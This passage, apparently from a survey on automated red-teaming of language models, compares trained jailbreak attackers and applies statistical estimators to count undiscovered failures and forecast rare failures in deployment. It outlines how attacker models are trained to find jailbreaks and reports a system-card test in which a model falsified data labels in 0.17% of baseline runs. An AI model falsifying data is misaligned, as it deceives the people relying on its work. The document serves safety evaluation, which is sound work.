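Another remedy is to decide what the attacker should achieve before it writes anything. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (December 2024). A language model generates many goals, each with its own scoring rule, and the attacker earns a reward only for achieving the goal it was given. If only B achieves a goal, A earns nothing for it. NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker divides the work in a similar way. Beutel and colleagues' attacker could still use the same trick for every goal, so they also reward it for attempts that differ from its earlier ones.

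*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the strategy from the wording. One model proposes a general strategy, and another applies it to each harmful request. If the strategy repeats earlier ones or the rewritten request loses its original meaning, the program penalizes the attacker and ends the attempt before calling the target. The program also tries each attack on a deliberately weakened copy of the target. An attack earns a reward of 1 if it works only on the copy and 2 if it works on both.

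On 16 open models, the best 100 strategies from Auto-RT succeeded 38.4% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% for plain reinforcement learning. The conference version of *Auto-RT* (2026) gives the improvement as "up to 16.63%", but this figure matches the average gain in percentage points, and the gains on individual models ranged from zero to 42 points. Liu and colleagues then defended each target against the strategies from the first round and attacked again. Auto-RT's average success rate hardly changed, at 38.2%, while plain reinforcement learning's fell to 16.0%.

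In Jailbreak-Zero, Hu and colleagues give the attacker a written description of a whole category of harm and let it choose the specific request. They then train it on pairs of working and failed attacks. To increase variety, they remove near-duplicates from the working attacks before training, which makes the cost of variety easy to measure:

| Working attacks used for training, per category | Average success rate | Topics per 1,000 successes |
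|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chosen at random | 56.2% | 182 |
| 2,000 left after removing near-duplicates from 5,000 | 52.5% | 346 |

At these average rates, collecting 1,000 successes takes about 1,780 attempts with the random selection and about 1,900 with the varied one, so around 7% more attempts give 90% more topics. However, the number of harm categories with a success rate above 10% fell from 13 to 12 out of 14, a loss of coverage that the averages don't show.

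Asking an untrained attacker for variety was less efficient. When Hu and colleagues showed it an earlier successful attack and told it to choose a different topic, its success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3%, and the number of topics rose only from 196 to 225.

Hu and colleagues also describe Jailbreak-Zero as the best-performing method at a given compute budget, based on a comparison of its untrained version with two rewriting attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR. With the same number of attacker calls, the untrained version succeeded on 98.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 92.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 91.0% and 37.5%, and PAIR reached 56.5% and 28.0%. Jailbreak-Zero's lead was slightly larger when each method used the same number of tokens.

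This supports writing many attacks in parallel over revising a few, at least against these two older models. But the comparison measures only success, so it doesn't show which method finds the most varied failures for a given budget. Matching methods by attacker calls also leaves out the computation used for screening. In the main HarmBench test, Jailbreak-Zero wrote 1,000 attacks per request, collected ten responses to each from small models, and sent the best 30 attacks to the target. This screening adds 10,000 responses and 10,000 judge calls per request.

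### Retraining the target

Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, changes the target during the search. Training runs for five rounds of 1,000 steps. After each round, the program trains the target to refuse the successful attacks found so far, then resets the attacker to its starting weights. Suppose this cuts A's success rate from 90% to 5%. B, at 30%, is now the better strategy, and an attacker that only maximises reward will switch to it. After the last round, a final attacker learns to imitate the successful attacks from every round.

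To compare Active Attacks with an ordinary GFlowNet, Yun and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each to refuse one method's attacks, then tested each copy against the other method's attacks. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks. The paper's abstract presents this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different attacks on different copies, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. The 31.28% is also uncertain, because its standard deviation over three runs was 25.5 percentage points. The direction of the result is more reliable, since the averages across four target models were 28.1% for Active Attacks and 0.24% for GFlowNet attacks.

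The extra variety lowered the success rate somewhat. Against the four models as they were before this retraining, Active Attacks succeeded 88.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.6% for the GFlowNet. Training the attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%.

That figure is for a target with 1.5 billion parameters, and retraining a large commercial model would take far more computation. The method also requires access to the target's weights, which outside testers rarely have. Even a developer has to retest the attacks from later rounds on the original model, because the attacker found them on a modified one. GPT-Red's self-play has a similar effect.

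### When are two failures the same?

All these results depend on how researchers measure variety. A common measure, the average distance between the embeddings of two attacks, can give the same score to very different collections. Suppose an attacker writes 500 copies of each of two unrelated attacks, which are at a distance of 1 from each other. The average distance is about 0.5, the same as for a thousand different attacks that are each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others.

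*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found other problems with earlier measurements. Some studies measured variety by the novelty bonuses recorded during training, but these bonuses compare each attack with a growing collection of earlier ones, so the standard kept changing. Some also counted gibberish. *RedRFT* instead scores each attack after training by how few others are close to it, multiplies this by the toxicity of the response, and leaves out gibberish.

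Zheng and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning methods using the same underlying training code, and none scored above 0.5 on their measure of variety. They conclude that there is much room for improvement, but the measure has no fixed maximum, so 0.5 doesn't mean half of what is possible. A sixth method, their own, scored much higher than two leading methods, but it was trained to maximize that same measure. GPT-2 was both the attacker and the target in every test, so the results may not apply to current models.

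Counting groups avoids the problem with averages, but the count depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a group. Hu and colleagues note that a loose setting puts almost all attacks into one group, while a strict one puts almost every attack in its own. In their tests, the counts changed with the setting, but the attacker trained on varied data found more topics than the other attacker at every setting. The ranking is therefore better supported than any particular count, such as 346 topics.

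Harm categories are easier to interpret than embedding distance. Yun and colleagues noticed that attacks with a fairly high embedding distance could still all belong to one category. For example, every sample they print from the ordinary GFlowNet is about finding out where someone lives. So they sort attacks into 11 harm categories, plus one for harmless prompts, and calculate the chance that two attacks fall into different categories. Active Attacks found attacks in six of the 11 harm categories.

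A category count is only as reliable as the classifier that assigns the categories. The paper's example for the specialised advice category is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus. This question adds a category to the count without revealing an obvious weakness, and a model trained to refuse such questions would be less useful.

Attacks with different wording, topics and categories can all exploit one flaw. Suppose a search finds 12 successful attacks by combining three disguises (a story, a history lesson and a safety review) with four harmful topics. All 12 work because the model accepts any harmless purpose the user claims.

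| Rule for grouping | Distinct failures |
|---|---|
| Different wording | 12 |
| Different topic | 4 |
| Different disguise | 3 |
| Different repair needed | 1 |

The last rule is the most useful for a lab that wants to fix its model, but it takes the most work because the lab has to make a repair and test again. Some of the studies above come close to applying it. After Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, 1,024 new attacks from the same attacker succeeded 0.75% of the time and formed about seven groups, down from 134. Many of the original groups may therefore have shared a weakness. The target may also have learned to refuse too much, which a lab could check by asking it harmless questions on the same topics.

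Variety in meaning is a poor guide to how many attacks will still work once a target has defences against them. Liu and colleagues tested a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people. The templates were more varied than Auto-RT's strategies, as measured by embedding similarity, yet their average success rate fell from 37.4% to 13.2% once the targets had defences against them. Auto-RT, by contrast, could search for new strategies after the defences were added.

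A lab that compares attackers should therefore choose its grouping rule before the search and apply it to every attacker. Otherwise it could count the 12 attacks in the example as anywhere from one to 12 failures.

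## How many failures remain when the search stops?

Once a lab has chosen a grouping rule, it can count the distinct failures a search found, but not those it missed. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, Corbet, Fisher and Williams showed that the counts of rare species in a sample contain information about the species missing from it. In red teaming, each kind of failure corresponds to a species and each successful attack to a captured animal.

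### Kinds seen once and kinds seen twice

Suppose a search produces 200 failures, which fall into 40 kinds. Twenty kinds appear once, ten appear twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 160 failures. (The numbers are invented.)

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed from wartime work with Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

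U ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. In the example, U is 20/200, or 10%.

To see why this works, let pᵢ be the share of the attacker's failures that belong to kind i. The probability that none of the first n failures is of kind i and the next one is equals pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the next failure is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in the first n failures is the sum of n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), and dividing it by n gives almost the same sum. The estimate therefore needs no assumption about how common the different kinds are.

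The 10% is the chance that the next failure is a new kind, and finding that failure may take many target calls. If the 200 failures took 2,000 calls, each call has a 1% chance of finding a new kind, so finding one should take about 100 more calls.

With 200 failures the estimate is still rough. A standard large-sample formula gives a 95% margin of about six percentage points. A guarantee that holds for any mix of common and rare kinds is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the maximum error as

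1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

where γ is the accepted risk that the true error is larger. With γ at 5% and 200 failures, this is about 36 points, and it takes more than 10,000 failures to bring it down to five. Both margins assume independent failures from an attacker that doesn't change.

The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of kinds:

S + f₁² / (2 · f₂)

S is the number of kinds of failure found, and f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In the example, the estimated total is 40 + 400/20 = 60, so about 20 kinds have not been found.

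Chao1 is a lower bound. Let λᵢ = n · pᵢ be the expected number of times kind i appears. For a rare kind, the chances of appearing zero times, once and twice are about e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the expected number of kinds seen once is at most twice the product of the expected number unseen and the expected number seen twice. The two are equal only if the rare kinds are all equally common. Otherwise, more kinds are missing than the formula gives. A thousand further kinds that together made up 1% of failures would account for only about two of the 200 failures in the sample, so they would be very hard to detect.

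Judge errors can instead make the estimate too high, because a false failure may look like nothing else in the sample and count as a kind seen once. If five of the 20 kinds seen once were false, the lab would have 195 failures of 35 kinds. The Good–Turing estimate would fall from 10% to 7.7%, and the Chao1 estimate from 60 kinds to 46.

The estimate also depends on the formula. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which counts the distinct meanings in a model's answers, describes a simpler formula that divides S by 1 − f₁/n. This formula gives 44 kinds for the example, because it ignores how much rarer the unseen kinds probably are.

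A lab may be more interested in what the next batch of tests will find than in the total. If the search produces m more failures, the expected number of new kinds is about

f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n · f₀ + f₁))^m]

where f₀ is the estimated number of missing kinds, here 20. Another 200 failures should reveal about 13 of them. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) found that Chao1 and a related estimator overshot when used for such a forecast on repeated answers from a language model, since they estimate the total instead.

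### Two attackers, two lists

A second method compares the lists of two attackers. Suppose the first finds 30 kinds of failure and the second finds 24, with 12 on both lists. The first attacker found half of the second one's kinds. If that half is typical, the first attacker found half of all the kinds there are, so the total is about 60:

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m = 30 · 24 / 12 = 60

The two lists contain 42 different kinds, which leaves about 18 unfound. Ecologists call this capture and recapture, because they mark the animals from a first catch and count the marked ones in a second. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, gives a total of (31 · 25)/13 − 1, or about 59. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have long used the method to estimate the defects left after an inspection, treating each inspector's list as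 one catch. The first such study covered 13 review sessions, but the researchers couldn't check their estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects.

The formula requires independent searches, meaning that the second attacker must be just as likely to find a kind that the first one found as a kind that the first one missed. Attackers built on similar models with similar training probably aren't independent. Suppose there are 100 kinds, and both attackers have a 50% chance of finding each of 50 easy kinds and a 5% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average each finds 27.5 kinds and they share 12.6, so the formula again gives 60, which is 40 too low. The estimate also leaves out kinds that neither attacker can find. If the two attackers specialise in different weaknesses, the estimate is too high, because they share few finds even when few kinds remain.

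In *HoF-Bench* (2026), vulnerabilities that were hard for one language model to find were usually hard for the others. Ten models searched for known vulnerabilities in real software. When the models had extra context about the code, all ten found 21 of the vulnerabilities and none found 11 others, nine of which were in C programs. On average, 8.1 models found each login or access-control flaw in JavaScript, but only 3.0 found each one in C.

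Running one attacker twice doesn't solve the problem. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), language models searched the same software for vulnerabilities in two separate runs. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of all flaws found were found by both runs. If the runs were of equal size, the formula implies that together they found about 77% of the total at 35% overlap and 99% at 83% overlap. These estimates cover only flaws that the same model can find with the same setup, so many others could remain even at 99%.

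False entries on a list raise the estimate. If one list is complete and correct, the estimate is the true number multiplied by the other list's length and divided by that list's number of correct entries. For example, if there are 60 real kinds of failure and the other list has 24 entries, half of them false, the estimate is 120.

### What software testers found

A fuzzer is a program that runs other software on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated each path through the software's code as a species and tested the estimates on AFL, a widely used fuzzer. One of the programs AFL tested was libjpeg-turbo, which many web browsers use to read images.

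After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths. It had seen 447 of these paths once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate is 447 / 63.6 million, or about seven new paths per million inputs, and by the Chao1 estimate AFL had found 78% of the paths within its reach. After 24 hours, the estimates were 0.8 new paths per million inputs and 98% of reachable paths, and Böhme suggests that the tester should probably stop at that point.

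The estimated total was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate, and the estimated total was 5,408. AFL had found 91% of that last total after 12 hours and 94% after 24. The estimates were good enough to show that progress had slowed, but the 24-hour estimate that 98% had been found was too high.

AFL had found no crashes. Böhme uses the discovery rate to put an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input triggers an error nobody has seen. A first crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so the residual risk can't be greater than the chance of seeing any new behaviour, which was about 0.8 per million after 24 hours. The bound covers only inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. A red team that has found no failures could use the same argument, but it would also have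 to sort harmless responses into kinds, finely enough that any failure would count as a new kind.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much more a fuzzer finds with more computing power. They ran AFL and another fuzzer, LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. Each run lasted six hours, with 20 runs for each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities and four for each of the other 263. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to find the same vulnerabilities in the 25 programs fell from five hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But finding each additional vulnerability within a fixed time required exponentially more machines.

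The first of these results is largely an assumption. Böhme and Falk divided the times in their records by 512 instead of running 512 machines, which turned 340 minutes into 40 seconds. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. In a small test with real parallel runs, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries gained little more from the extra machines than 32 purely random ones.

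The evidence for the second result is better, because that result depends on the shape of the discovery curves. Each doubling of speed added about the same number of new vulnerabilities, though on some programs each doubling added fewer than the last. A straight line explained at least 97% of the variation. The paper's opening illustration contains a slip. If 100 times more machines find five new bugs, the rule implies an average of 0.75 new bugs per doubling. Böhme and Falk give the chance of finding one as about 15% or less, which seems to be 0.75 as a share of the five bugs.

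The rule holds when there are about as many kinds of failure with a chance of one in 1,000 as with a chance of one in 2,000, one in 4,000 and so on. Each doubling of the search then makes one more of these groups likely to be found. The rule doesn't hold if all kinds are equally common or only one is left.

If kinds are spread in this way, the number seen once (f₁) stays about the same as the search continues, the number seen twice is half of that, and each doubling of the search adds f₁ · ln 2 new kinds. In the example with 200 failures, 20 kinds were seen once and ten were seen twice. These counts fit the pattern, in which case the next doubling would add about 14 new kinds, but they also fit a population with only 20 equally rare kinds left to find. The table compares the two.

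| Failures collected in total | New kinds, if 20 equally rare ones remain | New kinds, if each doubling adds 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 13 | 14 |
| 800 | 19 | 28 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 42 |
| 6,400 | 20 | 69 |

The forecasts for the next 200 failures are almost the same, but after five doublings they differ by a factor of more than three. A lab can therefore trust a forecast for the next batch more than an estimated total. Böhme likewise cites advice to extrapolate to no more than twice the original sample.

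If language models behave like the software in these tests, a lab can check known failures quickly by running more tests in parallel, but finding new ones this way soon becomes expensive. Several security researchers who replied to Böhme and Falk recommended building better fuzzers instead of adding machines. Using a different attacker changes how likely each failure is to turn up, and may make a rare kind of failure common.

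### Do the estimates work for language models?

An estimate of how many failures remain depends on the attacker as well as the target. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison of trained attackers, one attacker had about 940 successes in only three groups. At most two of those groups could have had a single member, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success would be a new kind would be 0.2% or less. Another attacker found 134 groups on the same target. An attacker that has collapsed to repeating a few kinds of failure therefore makes a search look nearly complete. A novelty bonus has the opposite effect, because an attacker that avoids repeating itself finds more kinds only once.

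Another problem is that Good–Turing assumes each kind of failure has a fixed chance of appearing, which isn't true when the attacker adapts during the search, as in *CART* (2026). AFL also adapts, by keeping inputs that reach new code and altering them further. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme forecast that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for random fuzzers "systematically and substantially" understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. Reaching the intended level of safety might take a test orders of magnitude longer than these estimates suggest. A red team can avoid part of this error by freezing the attacker's weights and memory at the end of a search and estimating risk only from a fresh batch of attacks. The estimate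 then applies only to the frozen attacker, not to what it might find with further learning.

One proposal is to wait until as many kinds of failure have appeared exactly once as exactly twice, on the theory that adaptation matters little by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this but has no results yet. If each doubling of the search adds the same number of new kinds, twice as many kinds appear exactly once as exactly twice, so the two counts won't be equal until the search is close to finding the rarest kinds.

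The estimate can also be too high. An agent's run may contain several failures that always occur together, and Good–Turing counts each of them separately. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the runs that contain at least one kind of failure seen in no other run. Suppose 200 runs contain 20 kinds of failure seen only once, 15 of them in one run and the other five in separate runs. Good–Turing gives 20/200, or 10%, while the corrected estimate is 6/200, or 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of the corrected estimate was a fifth of Good–Turing's. Waiting for Good–Turing to fall below a chosen threshold wasted about seven times as much testing time as waiting for the corrected estimate to do so.

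The rules for grouping results into kinds can change the answer even more. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini attacked the same system 100 times and took 98 different routes. If each route counts as a separate kind, the chance that the next run shows a new one is at least 96%. If the only kinds are full success and anything less, the search was finished after a few runs. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Splitting 14 activities into 78 categories, by sensor tilt and movement intensity, left a larger share of the data in categories with too few examples.

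Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose a way to check an estimator without knowing the true total. A tester can group the results into 15-minute blocks and then into one-hour blocks, and a reliable estimator should give similar totals for both. Liyanage and colleagues planned to test 12 estimators this way because the estimators' reliability was still unsettled. A red team could compare the estimates from blocks of 50 and 200 target calls.

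Repairs change the population of failures that the lab is trying to count. In *ARES* (2026), a repair reduced the rate at which an automated red-teamer found vulnerabilities from 63.5% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining failures were of a different kind, involving more complex reasoning or ambiguous requests. The lab can infer little about these from counts made before the repair, so it has to start a new sample. The timing of repairs also affects the estimate. According to the software engineering blog Shape of Code (2023), earlier fuzzing researchers fixed faults as they found them, while current ones leave them in place and find the same faults repeatedly. If a lab completely fixed each failure as soon as it was found, each kind would appear only once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is of a new kind would be 100%, however few were left.

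Many red-teaming records also lack the repeat counts that these formulas need. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports 300 successful attacks but counts only the first success against each target. French appears often among the successful techniques partly because the researchers tried it before other languages. Readers can tell from such a record which targets failed, but not how common each weakness was.

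### Few studies have tried this on language models

Very little published work seems to apply these estimators to the red teaming of language models. Researchers have used them for other questions about the models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), for example, estimates how much a model knows beyond what its answers have shown so far.

Red-teaming papers usually report the failures they found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures, including the rate of discovery, the number of threat categories covered and the novelty of the attacks, but none estimates what the search missed. *X-AgentRed* (2026) plots the number of successful harmful scenarios against the budget for three methods, which reached 192, 105 and 27 across four agents. The curves count every successful scenario, so they could keep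 rising even if the search had stopped finding new kinds of failure.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) grouped failures into clusters and found that models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864. It interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways. Part of the correlation may come from sample size, because a model that fails more often gives more failures to cluster, and a larger sample reveals more kinds of failure even when the underlying variety is the same. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each model would remove this effect.

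*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) comes closest to a discovery law for language models. It proposes that the number of known failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, which would match Böhme and Falk's result for software. This is a postulate, supported only by the final counts from existing lists of errors, and the paper notes that nobody has yet measured how the number of types grows with the sample. A lab that kept every failure from a fixed attacker, including repeats, could measure this growth by drawing random samples of 50, 100 and 200 failures and counting the types in each. It could also test Good–Turing and Chao1 on the same data, without new calls to the target model, by using the smaller samples to forecast the larger ones.

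## How far can a small test be extrapolated to deployment?

Estimates such as Good–Turing predict what one attacker would find if it kept searching. Before a release, a lab also wants to know how often the model will fail in real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of inputs, while deployed models process billions a day.

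### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a lab draws n inputs at random from the traffic it expects, runs each one once and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about ln 20, or 3.0, and the bound is

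p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the lab can rule out failure rates above 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 1,000 tests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but it may also be high enough to matter. A model that fails on one input in 10,000 will usually pass all 1,000 tests but still fail about 100 times per million uses.

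| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at the bound | Chance that a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes simple sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, bounding the failure rate at the two ends of that range takes 300,000 and three billion tests without a failure. A large developer can run 300,000 tests, but not three billion.

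The rule also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also doubles if the lab tracks 20 kinds of failure and wants 95% confidence in all 20 bounds at once. A single failure in the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The n tests must also be independent. Suppose a lab runs 100 inputs ten times each. If each input either always fails or never fails, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

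### Why the bound fails for a search

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs. If an attacker wrote them, the bound limits that attacker's success rate but not the failure rate for ordinary users, who write different inputs. Even for the attacker, the bound holds only if the attacker doesn't adapt during the test or keep repeating itself.

A small test can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate in deployment. A strong attacker tries inputs that are much more dangerous than ordinary ones, so after 1,000 failed attacks the failure rate in ordinary use may be far below 0.3%. But the attacker may never try the kind of input that causes failures for users, such as a long and innocent coding session, in which case the 1,000 failed attacks are no evidence about that kind of input.

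A small change to a prompt can raise the failure rate above the bound. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research in which Astra helped with simulated research on AI welfare. In 20,000 control runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no data labels, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% for that prompt. In 10,000 baseline runs, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, or 11 times that bound.

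A tester who oversamples risky inputs can still estimate the failure rate in deployment, but must weight each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of input x in deployment and Q(x) is its probability in the test. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose risky inputs make up 1% of traffic but half of 1,000 tests. Each risky input then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If five of the 500 risky inputs fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about ten risky inputs and probably included no failures.

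The estimate depends on the lab's belief that ordinary inputs are safe. The test includes only 500 such inputs, so their failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A more basic problem for red teams is that nobody knows P(x) for an attack that a language model has just invented. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) also warns that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

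### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

A clean test records the same result, no failure, for an input that is perfectly safe and for one that fails once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, distinguish the two by measuring each input's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when the target is sampled once. SABER forecasts what more attempts at the same requests would achieve, whereas this method forecasts what more inputs from the same source would do. It has five steps:

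1. Draw m inputs and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.4.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of the m inputs that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
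5. For a deployment with n inputs, find the score that a share of 1/n should reach, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. They have no proof that language models follow it, only an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the assumption has to be judged by how accurate the forecasts are.

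The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log p by the same factor. As a made-up example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the single riskiest input has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reduces −log₁₀ p from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in inputs.

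| Number of inputs | Elicitation probability of the riskiest input | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

If the lab had run each of the 1,000 inputs once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. The forecast is that a million inputs would include one that fails about one time in 15. This forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the riskiest test input had a probability of 0.032% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be 6.4% instead of 1.7%.

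Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities this way. The worst-query risk is the elicitation probability of the riskiest input. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each input runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if every single input is unlikely to fail. If 100,000 inputs are each run once, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

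### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now old models. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the longest extrapolations covered almost three orders of magnitude. They compared these forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical inputs instead of the riskiest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

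| Quantity | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Although the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. A lab that makes only one forecast can't tell whether its forecast is one of these.

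For safety, the direction of the error matters more than its size, because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is. The extreme-value fit to the highest scores underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases. The log-normal baseline did so in 72%, usually by more. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the extreme-value fit tends to overestimate the risk.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate in a single pass from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. But harmful responses can be worded in many ways, and outsiders often can't see those probabilities. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 responses to each query, or 500 when the behaviour was very rare, and measured the share that contained a key piece of information.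 In some cases, the riskiest test query produced that information less than half the time, but a later query produced it more than half the time. The forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases.

The small test samples each input repeatedly, so 1,000 inputs with 100 responses each take 100,000 target calls. With the same budget, a lab could run 100,000 different inputs once each. If none produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.003%, with no assumption about the shape of the tail. The forecast is more useful beyond that scale, or when the lab can stop sampling early on inputs that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

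The forecasts also assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same source and differ only in number. The simulated users didn't adapt, but real attackers change their approach when it fails, and people share what works. Ordinary users also find new uses for a more capable model. Nobody has checked the method at deployment scale. Going from 1,000 inputs to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, while the longest extrapolation in the study covered three.

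Later work adds only a little evidence on this point. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory in a similar way. It tested 309 harmful queries with 25 paraphrases each, and 30% of these 7,725 prompts gave a reliable forecast of the worst risk among the other 70%, a set only a little more than twice as large. If the random split separated individual paraphrases, almost every query also had paraphrases in both parts, which makes the forecast easier. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead trains the model so that its worst behaviour on a large set of tasks can be forecast from a small one.

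### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) combines a search for severe behaviour with an estimate of its probability. The method, RareTrap, moves towards such behaviour in stages and tracks how rare each stage is. It needs only the target's responses, so it also works on commercial models.

Let F be the failure, such as a response of at least 20,000 tokens, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be milder events on the way to it, such as responses of at least 900 or 1,700 tokens. Every response that reaches a later event has also passed the earlier ones, so

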